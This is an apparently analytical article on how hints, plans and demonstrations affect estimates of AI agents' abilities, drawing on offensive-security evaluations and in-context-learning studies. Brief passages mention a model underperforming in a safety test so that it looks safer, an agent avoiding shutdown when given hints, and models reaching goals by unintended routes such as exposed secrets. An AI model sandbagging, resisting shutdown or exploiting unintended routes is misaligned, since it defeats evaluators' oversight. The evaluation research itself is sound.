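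In their block-building tests, Everitt and colleagues estimate a model's ability from its performance on subtasks, without telling it how to do the whole task. When the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, they first record the model's errors in measuring single blocks. They then run 10,000 simulations in which an imaginary builder makes errors of that size, picks the two blocks that seem tallest and stacks them. The average height of these towers is their estimate of the model's ability.

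Predicting an agent's performance on a whole task from its skill at the parts gives researchers a number to compare with the result. If the agent beats that number, they know they misjudged its abilities. The prediction also keeps them from blaming the agent for errors it can't avoid. On a task that required planning and building, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their skills at the parts predicted.

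The simulated builder measures, compares and stacks because the researchers programmed it to, so the estimate credits the model with breaking the task into subgoals when the researchers did that. Everitt and colleagues therefore caution that the model has to see how the parts fit together. They judged from the logs that the models nearly always had the right general approach. But on the three tasks that required choosing among arrangements of blocks, all the models needed a nudge before they reliably understood that their first idea might not be the best.

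In the queue task, suppose an agent can read a price list, save a job's state, cancel the job and resubmit it, each with a success rate of 95 percent. Multiplying the four rates gives about 81 percent, which is a fair estimate of how often the agent could carry out the plan for moving a job. If it would think of that plan in only one run out of ten when given just the goal, it would succeed about 8 percent of the time.

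Researchers can also report the two quantities separately. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines a model's "natural capability" as its success rate without any of the prerequisite results, and its "intrinsic capability" as its success rate when the researchers supply those results correctly. For a third measure, the researchers supply false results, which may mislead the model or may still guide its reasoning. The researchers again identified the prerequisites themselves, but readers can at least see how much the model depended on them.

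On one account, an agent is able to do something if it succeeds when given only the goal. This account best fits the comparison with an unprompted run, because the agent had no plan in that run either. It also seems to give the right answer about a locked safe. Somebody who knows the combination can open it, and somebody who doesn't can't unless they have two free weeks to work it out.

The account needs a threshold as well as a budget, because an agent may succeed by luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them within a limit on computation. Above some minimum probability, the model counts as reliably able; near zero, success is practically impossible; in between, results vary a lot from one attempt to the next. An agent that finds the night queue in one attempt out of twenty falls in this middle range. If its attempts are independent,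 it has about an even chance of finding the queue at least once in 14 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 60. Evaluators who allow one attempt could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who allow sixty, and both would be right for the budget they tested.

The main weakness of the goal-only account is that it can miss abilities, because an agent that misreads the instruction, settles for a mediocre result or gives up early looks unable to do the task. The account also leaves out what the agent could do with help from a user, another agent or a web page, which for many practical purposes matters more than what it can do alone. It is still the best of the three readings of "could have" in the unprompted run, and the other two are better seen as sources of evidence about it.

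### How much a success should change the estimate

An example with invented but plausible numbers can show how strong that evidence is. In this example, an agent is "able alone" if it can usually do the task within the budget when given only the goal, and evaluators initially see a 50% chance that it is able alone.

They give the agent a full plan. If it is able alone, it will succeed with probability 0.98. If it isn't, it will still succeed with probability 0.80, since following a good plan is much easier than finding one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is able alone, after it succeeds, is

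(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.49 / 0.89 ≈ 0.55.

The evaluators have learned almost nothing from the success. If the agent fails, the calculation uses the probabilities of failure, 0.02 and 0.20, and gives 0.01 / 0.11, or about 0.09.

With a goal-only instruction, an agent that is able alone might succeed with probability 0.70, because able agents also have bad runs. One that isn't might succeed with probability 0.05, by luck. The results are then quite different:

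| Instruction | Estimate before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Goal only | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.24 |

Both changes occur because the plan raises the success rate of able agents from 0.70 to 0.98 and that of the others much more, from 0.05 to 0.80. Nearly every agent then succeeds, so success hardly distinguishes able agents from the others, and the few failures come mostly from agents that lacked the ability.

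Repeating the instructed run doesn't solve this. The 0.80 probably means that most agents that couldn't succeed alone can follow the plan every time and some never can, rather than that each of them fails one time in five. Five successes in a row then show that this agent can follow the plan, which the first success had already made fairly clear. If each run were independent evidence, five successes would raise the estimate to 0.73.

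An agent that fails when given only the goal but succeeds when also given the plan shows the pattern psychologists call a production deficiency. If the two results are independent given the agent's ability, the estimate falls to 0.28. Together, the runs suggest that the agent probably couldn't have succeeded alone, although an evaluator who looked only at the second run would call it proof that the agent could have.

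The numbers depend on how much of the difficulty the plan removes. For some tasks, carrying out the steps is harder than knowing them. If each step required real skill, so that an agent without the ability could follow the plan successfully only 20 percent of the time, a success would raise the estimate to 0.83. Evaluators who want to defend a detailed instruction could show that weaker agents fail with it, which would be direct evidence that the instruction doesn't remove most of the difficulty.

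### When a test should include hints

When an evaluator is trying to show that an agent is not dangerous, a failure is more informative if the agent was given hints. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether an agent could break into a well-defended network. If the agent fails when given only the goal, it may have missed one idea that it would find on another attempt or that a user could supply. If it fails even when given the plan, the laboratory has better grounds for thinking that it can't break in. Generous help is therefore appropriate in such a test. OpenAI's security evaluation, described in the next section, has three levels of help and can serve this purpose.

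A success in the same test is a reason to look further. It shows that the agent is dangerous in the hands of somebody who has the plan, which may be enough to call for safeguards, but whether the agent could do it alone remains nearly as uncertain as before. The hints were included to make a failure more convincing, so it is a mistake to use a success to explain what the agent did in an unprompted run. For example, an evaluator might argue that an agent could have avoided shutdown and didn't because it has no such aim. That argument is weaker if the agent has only avoided shutdown when given hints, because it may not have been able to do so without them.

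Failure with hints is strong evidence of inability only if able agents would almost always have succeeded with them. If a bad plan lowered able agents' probability of success from 0.98 to 0.85, a failure would lower the estimate only to 0.43. Siegler's five-year-olds did not benefit from help that assumed they were already looking at distances, but they could learn once somebody pointed the distances out. Evaluators should also try more than one method before ruling an ability out, since an agent that can't carry out the plan it was given may have a different one that works.

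The agent must also be making an effort. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the two-block tower task, it did better than without the encouragement, but still much worse than expected from its measuring skill. A model that doesn't use its full ability when stacking blocks may do the same in a safety test, and its failure would then make it look safer than it is.

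## How much does success rise when the prompt gives locations, facts or a rough plan?

Security researchers have measured real success rates, unlike the invented ones in the earlier comparison of a full plan with a bare goal. They often give an agent the same task with different amounts of information, because attackers differ in what they know. One may have only a website's address, while another has read a public report of a flaw in the website's software. The agents attack simulated networks or isolated copies of real programs.

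### A plan that was not enough

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) introduced a test called Cyber Range in the system card, a safety report published with a model, for o3 and o4-mini. The agent has to reach a goal on a simulated network by finding and combining weaknesses. The test originally had two scenarios. The easier one, Simple Privilege Escalation, has only two machines and a shorter route to the goal. The harder one, Online Retailer, has a network like that of a small internet shop, and the agent has to get from one machine to sensitive data in the shop's cloud storage. All the weaknesses in Online Retailer are of known types, and OpenAI expected models to have some success with each one separately. But the agent doesn't know where the weaknesses are, and it has to work out which steps to take and in what order.

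Each scenario came in three versions. In the first, the agent got only the goal and a login key. In the second, it also got a rough plan, and in the third, it got partial code for the solution.

No model solved either scenario with only the goal or with the plan. With the code, o3 and o4-mini solved both. Scoring can't explain the difference, because it was stricter with the code. OpenAI measured the success rate of single attempts in that version, while in the other two it gave a model credit for succeeding at least once in 12 attempts.

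The plan did help, though. OpenAI also recorded which intermediate milestones each agent reached, such as finding a particular password. In Online Retailer, the models didn't get far with only the goal, but o3 and o4-mini got much further with the plan, because it listed which parts of the network mattered and roughly in what order. They then got stuck at a step they could pass only with the code. In the easier scenario, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone with only the goal but failed at the end. Milestones are a rough measure, since OpenAI left out some necessary steps that it couldn't detect reliably.

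Treating the version with code as an instructed run would have wrongly suggested that o3 could have attacked the network unprompted. But having the code was not enough to succeed. Older models didn't always read it properly, and GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini could not solve Online Retailer even with it. The success of o3 and o4-mini with the code therefore showed that they could keep to the task and run complicated commands across several machines.

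### The first successes without a plan

By August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, the company had expanded Cyber Range to five scenarios and dropped the version with code because it made the task too easy. A few agents could now solve the easier original scenario with only the goal, but not often:

| Date of report | Model | Simple Privilege Escalation | Online Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Only with code | Only with code |
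| August 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 1 of 30 attempts with only the goal | 0 of 30 with only the goal |
| August 2025 | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 2 of 30 with only the goal, consistently with a plan | Only with a plan |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Passed | Passed |

ChatGPT agent had failed all 16 attempts at the easier scenario in its system card. An agent with a 1-in-30 success rate would fail 16 times in a row about 58 percent of the time, so the earlier result was not surprising.

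The larger GPT-5-thinking solved nothing when the prompt gave only the goal, and it did worse than the smaller model when given a plan. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger model typically worked for a shorter time. If so, being told to keep working might have helped it more than extra information.

For the November results, a pass means at least one success in 16 attempts. OpenAI describes no hints in these runs but doesn't explicitly say that it withheld them. The first success on Online Retailer by a model given only the goal therefore probably came in November 2025, seven months after o3 and o4-mini had failed with a plan. By December, three models had passed both original scenarios, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025).

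OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a new scenario in which the agent must notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functions and use what it learns to take over the server. OpenAI ran hint ablations, experiments that remove hints and measure the change in success. Earlier models solved the scenario only when OpenAI gave them a few particular memory addresses, while GPT-5.3-Codex worked out the whole attack without them.

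GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios then in the test. Some successes came by routes that the designers hadn't intended. GPT-5.2-Codex had solved one scenario this way, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it after OpenAI closed the route. In two others, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets in a logging service that the designers had left exposed. A plan in the prompt would have directed the agent to the intended route, and OpenAI might not have discovered the unintended ones.

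The simulated networks also make the task somewhat easier. They contain fewer irrelevant details than real ones, which makes the best route easier to find, much as a short list of tools does. They also lack defenders who might interrupt an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes tests on harder targets, where two of the company's models could find flaws and develop parts of an attack but couldn't complete one independently against a well-defended system.

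Some newer tests come close to giving the agent only a goal. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, describes one in which the agent must reach a stated objective on a real system without being told where to look or how to attack. When Irregular earlier tested GPT-5.3-Codex on other challenges, the agent often stopped to ask for hints or gave up, although its instructions told it not to. OpenAI reports that Irregular then had it continue. Restarting an agent reveals that the work isn't finished, even though it doesn't provide a method.

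### Telling the agent where the flaw is

A rough plan gives several kinds of help at once, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, added information in stages. They tested agents on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Each level includes the information from the one before:

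| Level | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Address of the application | Address of the entry point |
| 1 | Which pages have flaws | Map of the internal network |
| 2 | What type of flaw each page has | Specific weaknesses and other hints |

The best of the six agents used GPT-5.5. At level 0, it succeeded on 16.1 percent of the web flaws and 31.7 percent of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, these figures rose to 33.0 and 46.3 percent.

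On the web applications, most agents improved substantially at level 1, by as much as 22 percentage points. Also telling them the type of flaw brought smaller, less consistent gains. Finding the right page was evidently the main obstacle. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11 percent of those six away. The agents often stayed on common pages and never reached parts of the application that appear only after a user has done something else.

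On the company networks, the map helped several agents very little. They still had to decide which machines were worth attacking and how to get from one to the next, and they wasted many steps on machines with no weakness they could use. Information about specific weaknesses, which makes up most of level 2, helped more clearly.

The percentages for GPT-5.5 are averages over three attempts. Without hints (level 0), it solved 28.2 percent of the web tasks and 43.9 percent of the network tasks in at least one of the three attempts, which is nearly as many as it solved in an average single attempt with hints. The agents were also limited to 150 steps for a web application and 500 for a network, so hints may have helped partly by leaving them more steps for the attack.

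Another part of the gain may come from the scoring. At level 0, the agent looks for as many flaws as it can, but Liu and colleagues count only those on their list. GPT-5.5's main score, for example, excluded a previously unknown flaw it found in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media. An agent that knows which pages contain the listed flaws will spend less time on unlisted ones.

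Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, have the same problem in a stronger form. Their test contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent has to reproduce a flaw by writing an input that makes the old version of a program crash but not the repaired version. There are four levels of information:

| Level | What the agent gets | Success of an agent using GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
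| 0 | The program's source code | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw | About 9.4% |
| 2 | Also a record of the crash, with the functions and lines involved | Much higher than at level 1 |
| 3 | Also the repair and the repaired code | Much higher than at level 1 |

The descriptions have a median length of 24 words and usually give the approximate location, type and cause of the flaw. These details are valuable hints, but they also specify which flaw the agent must reproduce. At level 0, the agent may look for any flaw but succeeds only if it reproduces the intended one. Across all their experiments, Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that didn't count because they crashed the repaired program, though some of these revealed previously unreported flaws. Adding the description at level 1 therefore both specifies the goal and helps the agent reach it. The later steps don't change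 the goal, so they better measure how much hints help.

An agent that seems to lack information may instead need to reason more. On a subset of 300 tasks, all with the description, GPT-5's success rose from 7.7 to 22.0 percent when it did more reasoning. GPT-4.1 gained less from the description, although the two increases come from different models and sets of tasks.

A model may also remember a flaw from its training data. Among 142 flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the agent reproduced five without a description and eight with one. The difference could be due to chance, so it is uncertain how much the descriptions help with flaws that are new to the model.

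### Earlier tests with and without a description

Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported the largest measured gain in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). They tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 publicly known flaws. It exploited 13 (87 percent) when given each flaw's public description and one (7 percent) without it.

*CVE-Bench*, by Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), makes a similar comparison on 40 flaws in web applications. Its "zero-day" prompt gives only a general description of the task, as if nobody yet knew about the flaw. Its "one-day" prompt also describes the flaw, as if it had just become public. The best success rates were 13 percent without the flaw description and 25 percent with it, though one agent did no better with it. The description helps little if an agent can't carry out the attack or would have found the flaw anyway.

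Newer models need the description much less. On 34 of the 40 tasks, OpenAI reports average success rates of 87 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex and 90 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex with the zero-day prompt and no access to the applications' source code. A perfect hint could add only 10 points to the second figure. An evaluator who relied on the 2025 results would greatly overestimate how much a description helps a current agent.

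Another way to help an agent is to lead it through the task. One early collection of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver usually proves success by retrieving a hidden string, divided each task into subtasks. Many of the tasks were too hard for the agents of the time, and the subtasks let the designers measure partial progress. But somebody who knew the solution wrote the subtasks, so an agent that completes them all might not have thought of the steps itself.

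### Eight models and one function

In April 2026, two security companies got very different results on the same kind of task because they gave models different amounts of code. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had publicized a software flaw as an example of what its AI could find. One of the companies, AISLE, gave eight other models the function (a named section of a program) that contained the flaw, along with some context. All eight found the flaw.

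This was weaker evidence that the ability was common than it seemed, because the people who prepared the test knew where the flaw was and had already picked out the function for the models. Another company, Semgrep, measured how much that mattered by giving models whole files. GPT-5.4 ranked the right function as its top suspect in two of eight runs. When Semgrep showed it the function alone, it succeeded in all eight. If the amount of code made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about once in 290 tries.

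Length could explain some of that difference, since a model may read a long file less accurately than a short excerpt. But an agent searching a real project would face even more of this difficulty. The typical project in *CyberGym* has more than 1,100 files and nearly 390,000 lines of code. Semgrep's models received the right file, which spared them most of the search too.

AISLE later ran a control with the repaired version of the function, and most of the models still reported a flaw. The original result is therefore weaker evidence that the models understood the mistake, because a model that finds fault with any code would also have passed that test. Asking a model what is wrong with a single function also suggests that something is, much like a hint that tells an agent a solution exists.

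Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program has 1,000 functions and only one is faulty. Suppose also that a model flags the faulty function every time but flags 60 percent of the sound ones too. It would get a perfect score if tested only on the faulty function. If it searched the whole program, someone would have to check about 600 flagged functions, only one of them faulty.

AISLE replied that a good search system narrows the search in the way AISLE's test did. This is a reasonable point about products, because a company can write software that divides a program into small pieces, sends the suspicious ones to a cheap model and checks the answers. If that software works well, the model may never need to search a large program. But the software has to choose the pieces without knowing where the flaw is, and it has to reject false reports. A test on a function that a person has chosen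 can't show how well the software does either. Measuring that would require running the whole system on a program without giving it the flaw's location, and counting both correct and false reports.

AISLE sells a system that uses AI to find flaws, and Semgrep sells tools for scanning code, so both benefit if customers believe that a model needs specialized software around it. Anthropic benefits if customers think its model is exceptional. Still, Semgrep's comparison and AISLE's own control both point to the same limitation of the original test. The test showed that eight models could identify a flaw in a function somebody had chosen, but it did not show whether any of them could have found that function.

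### Locating, planning and executing

To attack a system, an agent has to locate a flaw, plan how to exploit it and carry out the plan. If we leave planning aside for now, the probabilities multiply as they did for the queue agent's plan. An agent that locates the flaw with probability *L* and can then exploit it with probability *E* succeeds with probability *L* × *E* when given only the goal, and *E* when also given the location. Dividing the first result by the second gives *L*, the agent's chance of locating the flaw without help.

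The last column of this table applies that calculation to the published results:

| Test | Success with less information | Success with more | Gain in percentage points | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | 7% | 87% | 80 | 8% |
| CVE-Bench, best results | 13% | 25% | 12 | 52% |
| CyberGym levels 0 and 1, GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% | 5.9 | 37% |
| AgentCyberRange web applications, GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% | 16.9 | 49% |
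| AgentCyberRange networks, GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 46.3% | 14.6 | 68% |

These shares are only rough estimates of *L*. Most of the hints also describe the type or cause of the flaw, which makes it easier to exploit as well as to find. In those cases, the calculation underestimates how often the agent would have located the flaw by itself. The CyberGym figure is also less reliable because the agent at level 0 doesn't know which flaw counts. On the company networks, the hints also help with planning, so that share measures a mixture of skills.

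The formula explains why the same hint can be decisive in one test and useless in another. If *E* is zero, a location adds nothing to the success rate. Something similar happened in the first version of Cyber Range, where the plan took o3 and o4-mini past locating and ordering, but they failed at executing. If *L* is close to one, the hint adds almost nothing, because the agent would probably have found the flaw anyway. The gain is largest for an agent that is good at exploiting flaws and bad at finding them, as GPT-4 seems to have been with the 15 flaws in the 2024 test. OpenAI reports the opposite pattern for GPT-5.6, which seems better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. A location would probably help such an agent less than working code would.

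The table's rows don't support a general estimate of how much a hint helps. The average gain is about 26 percentage points, but none of the five gains is close to that. The order of the rows also depends on the measure. CyberGym shows the smallest gain in percentage points, but its success rate rose by a factor of 2.7, more than in any other test except the one from 2024.

The tests also differ in almost everything that could affect the gain. The help could be a public report of a flaw, a list of pages or a map of a network. Some researchers average over attempts, while others count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which raises low success rates more than high ones and so tends to shrink the ratio between them. The agents had different tools and different limits on how long they could work. The researchers also chose the flaws in different ways, and any hint about location will look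 valuable if the flaws are hard to find but easy to exploit.

Comparisons within one test avoid most of these problems if the agent, tools, limits and scoring stay the same, though the results apply only to that agent and those tasks. To learn how much the night-queue hint contributed to their agent's success, evaluators have to give the same agent the same jobs without the hint and see how often it finds the cheaper queue. They can't work this out from security tests.

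## What do worked demonstrations add?

Most of the hints in the security tests were statements, such as a list of pages with flaws, and a reader can see what information each one contains. A demonstration is harder to assess because a model could use the task, the solution or the solution's format.

Suppose the evaluators give the queue agent a log of a colleague's work from last month. The colleague wanted to run some simulations cheaply, and the log lists every command. The agent could get several kinds of help from it:

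| What the agent may get from the log | Example |
|---|---|
| The format | How to type a command so that the scheduler accepts it |
| Which known task this is | The aim is to run jobs cheaply, which the agent already knows how to do |
| A new rule | The scheduler rejects any job whose name doesn't begin with the project's code |
| A plan to copy | Save the job's state, cancel it and resubmit it to the night queue |

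An agent that needed only the format or a reminder of the aim from the log already had most of the ability, but one that needed the rule or the plan may have lacked it in the unprompted run. Researchers test what a model takes from its examples by corrupting one feature of them at a time and checking whether performance falls.

### Examples with the wrong answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 solved examples of a task, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, and then a new case. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, scores for nearly all the models fell by no more than 5 percentage points across 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. A model that was learning the task from its examples should have done badly with random answers.

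Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four setups. Using random English words as the answers reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the models had to produce the answer themselves. When the researchers listed texts without answers, or answers without texts, the models did about as well as with no examples. The examples evidently helped by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and how texts and answers were laid out.

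Success after a demonstration can show that a model already had the ability. For example, randomly labeled reviews contain no information about what makes a review positive, so a model that classifies new reviews correctly after being shown randomly labeled ones must already have been able to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

The result is an average, though, with exceptions such as the model GPT-J, which lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases. Min and colleagues also warned that examples may not work for a task whose answers a model hasn't already learned from its training text.

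Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested whether models can learn such a task. They removed the instructions and replaced the answers with numbers, which they reassigned at random for each prompt. A positive review might be a 1 in one prompt and a 0 in the next, so the model could learn what each number meant only from the examples. Small models did poorly even with more examples, but large models improved steadily as the number of examples grew. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the real answers. When the examples had random answers in ordinary words, performance hardly changed with model size or the number of examples.

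Pan and colleagues call these two uses of examples task learning and task recognition. Most of the earlier random-answer experiments used models small enough to rely mainly on recognition, so evaluators can't assume that a large model only recognizes a familiar task in its examples. Still, the large models here only had to learn a new name for a distinction they probably already knew, and they improved less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

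### When the examples only help the grader

Both of those studies used models that are now old and had them choose from a fixed set of answers. A later study of mathematics problems found that worked solutions can raise a strong model's score without making it better at mathematics.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested models on school-level and competition problems, with and without step-by-step solutions in the prompt. The prompt told the models to put their answers in a marked box, but a widely used scoring program took the last number in the text as the answer, so it counted some correct answers as wrong. The solutions seemed to help at first because models that had seen them more often ended with the answer in the form the program expected.

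When the researchers changed the program to read the boxed answer, recent models such as the larger Qwen2.5 models generally did as well or better without any solutions. Replacing half the text in the solutions with "XXX" made little difference to most of these models. Solutions written by stronger models didn't reliably help either.

Weaker and older models, such as Llama 2 7B, did improve with worked solutions even after the correction, so format can't explain their gains. Cheng and colleagues think the solutions supplied intermediate steps that these models had trouble producing themselves. The same demonstration can therefore correct one model's formatting and teach another how to reason through the problem, so whether it is a serious hint depends on the agent.

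The scoring error could also mislead an evaluator about the run without examples. An agent marked wrong without examples and right with them may have had the right answer both times.

### A household agent that needs the right kind of example

The demonstrations given to an agent usually contain a whole sequence of actions, which the agent could copy as a plan. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tests how much agents depend on such copying.

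The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text-only household simulation. It has six types of task: putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. The agent types commands such as "go to cabinet 1", and it can't see what is in most places until it goes there.

ReAct is a method of prompting in which the agent writes short notes between its actions, for example that it has found the spray bottle and now needs to take it. The standard prompt contains two solved examples of the same type as the new task, complete with such notes. Verma and colleagues changed the examples and left the new tasks alone. Average success rates, in percent, were:

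| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Notes replaced with placebo text | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Notes collected at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Different destination, with some pointless actions | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
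| One example of another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples of another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The results are most consistent in the bottom row, where both examples came from another type of task. No model there succeeded more than 6.6 percent of the time, although the types share up to 80 percent of their actions. One matching example was often enough to prevent such low success rates. With one matching example and one of another type, only some models did significantly worse than with two matching examples, although Verma and colleagues write that performance fell significantly. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Opus did slightly better.

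Some of the agents given the wrong examples may not have known the command for putting an object down. For tasks that required putting an object somewhere, the replacement examples showed how to examine one under a lamp, which doesn't use that command. In one published log, the agent found the pencil it needed but failed to find a place for it on the shelves, and eventually wrote that no household members were available to help.

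But an agent can also fail when its examples include every command it needs. In another test, GPT-3.5 Instruct got examples of heating an object, which include picking it up and putting it in the microwave. Its success rate at simply putting objects somewhere fell from 18 percent to zero. When it got examples of putting one object somewhere and had to do the same with two, its success rate fell from 52 to 9 percent. The agent couldn't shorten the plan in the first case or repeat it in the second.

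These agents' success with matching examples was therefore weak evidence that they could have planned the task alone. An evaluator who showed them how to heat an apple and then asked them to heat a potato would mostly have tested whether they could reuse that plan with a different object.

The study has no version without examples, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from losing a useful plan and how much from following an unsuitable one. Another test suggests that copying examples too literally can do harm. The researchers made 36 synonym substitutions in the examples, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", but kept the simulation's original vocabulary. GPT-3.5 Turbo then failed almost every task, possibly because it typed names that the simulation didn't recognize.

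### Do the notes in the examples matter?

Verma and colleagues also conclude that the notes have little to do with the agents' success. Their evidence comes from replacing the notes with a placebo instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, which contains no information about the task.

Their own results support the claim for some models but not for Claude Opus. With the placebo text, GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3 to 36.6 percent, while Claude Opus's fell from 56.6 to 30 percent. Each model attempted only 60 tasks, so GPT-4 gained about 8 successes and Claude Opus lost about 16. The evidence for Claude Opus's fall is stronger than the evidence for GPT-4's rise because, if the runs were independent, a difference as large as Claude Opus's would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, and one as large as GPT-4's more than one time in ten.

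*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) added a version in which the examples had the same actions but no notes. The notes seem to have hindered the newer of two GPT-4 versions, which succeeded in 70 percent of tasks without them and 26.7 percent with them. Claude Opus again did better with the notes, succeeding in 56.6 percent of tasks compared with 43.3 percent without them.

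Even where removing the notes does no harm, agents may still need the plan, which the placebo version left in place. In the standard examples, a note about needing to take the spray bottle comes just before the command that takes it. Without the note, the agent still sees the command and its place in the sequence.

Bhambri and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, which scored zero in every version because it added explanations to its commands and the simulation couldn't interpret them. They chose not to write software to clean up its output, since the other models hadn't had that help. We can therefore tell almost nothing from these scores about whether GPT-4o could plan the tasks.

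Somewhat newer models still benefited greatly from demonstrations. In *HIPLAN*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a library of 500 expert solutions to ALFWorld tasks, each divided into about six subgoals. For a new task, their software finds solutions to similar tasks in the library, and the model uses them to write a list of subgoals. Before each action, the model also writes itself a hint based on how the experts completed a similar subgoal. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 50 percent of tasks with ordinary ReAct prompting and 94 percent with this system. On tasks with two objects, its success rate rose from 18 to 82 percent.

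Some of that gain probably comes from the extra reasoning the model does when it writes a hint at every step. But the model did worse than the full system when it wrote its hints without seeing the experts' actions, so the demonstrations evidently contributed too. Li, Chang and colleagues didn't try examples of the wrong type, so their results don't show whether newer models can adapt a plan better than GPT-4 did in 2024. The strongest current agents may be less brittle.

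### Demonstrations on tasks that were already clear

If demonstrations mainly supply missing steps, they should help most when the agent couldn't have worked out the steps from the description. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) provide some evidence for this in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 85 Google Slides tasks, of which 42 had precise descriptions with explicit success criteria and 43 had short, open-ended descriptions, such as "make this slide look more professional".

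The agent attempted each task three times under each of five conditions, and a task counted as passed if at least two attempts succeeded. In one condition the agent saw no demonstration, and in another it saw a flat log, which is a numbered list of a user's clicks and keystrokes. In a third, it saw the same actions grouped under named subgoals, such as "Open text box tool", with some extra annotations. The other two conditions tested parts of that format separately.

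The agent passed between 85.7 and 88.1 percent of the precisely described tasks under every condition, a difference of one task. It passed 76.7 percent of the other tasks without a demonstration, 86.0 percent with the flat log and 90.7 percent with the subgoals. The 9.3-point gain from the flat log was not statistically significant, but the 14-point total gain with the subgoals was. Removing the annotations while keeping the subgoals did not change the pass rate on these tasks.

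One task was to add contact information to slide 3, which had a title but no area for body text. Without a demonstration, the agent had the right goal but was missing the step of creating a text box, so it tried to write in the missing area and usually failed. It succeeded every time when given a demonstration of somebody opening the text box tool, drawing a box and typing in it.

The results for individual tasks suggest that this was typical. The demonstrations seem to have filled gaps in the procedure, rather than clarifying goals that a vague description left unclear. The flat log turned six failures into passes, and the goal was fairly clear in all six. They included adding a blank slide at the end, duplicating a slide and changing its title, and using a sans-serif font throughout. Making a slide "look professional" is a vaguer goal, but the agent could do that to the evaluator's satisfaction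 without any help.

Subgoals added another 4.7 points, all from two tasks that the agent had completed in every attempt without a demonstration. With the flat log, it failed one of them every time and the other in two of three attempts. Subgoals prevented most of these failures. In one of the two tasks, the flat log mixed together actions on the title and the subtitle, and the agent confused them. The agent passed another six tasks with either format, succeeding in all three attempts at each with the flat log, so the gain doesn't mean that subgoals revealed steps missing from the log.

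On the precisely described tasks, some gains and losses canceled out. With a demonstration, the agent went from usually failing to always passing on three tasks. On two others, the demonstrations contained details such as colors or coordinates that didn't suit the new task, and the agent went from always passing to always failing. Demonstrations can therefore help on some tasks even when their average effect is near zero.

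The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had described each task in both ways. Their two groups contain different tasks, so something other than the descriptions may explain why only one group benefited. They also tested only one model in one application. Still, the individual results resemble the case of a queue agent that pursues low cost but doesn't know the method.

### Choosing the examples

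The choice of demonstrations can give an agent information that isn't visible in any one of them. In the standard ReAct prompt, the examples match the type of the new task. The agent doesn't have to recognize that type because the person who wrote the prompt already did.

Choosing a prompt by test results draws on information beyond the examples it contains. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, studied this for the wording of prompts. Earlier researchers had described models as learning from a handful of examples but had used many more examples, with known answers, to choose the best wording. Perez and colleagues asked what would happen if they had only the handful to choose with. They tested nine models on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, with up to 16 wordings for each kind and five solved examples in the prompt.

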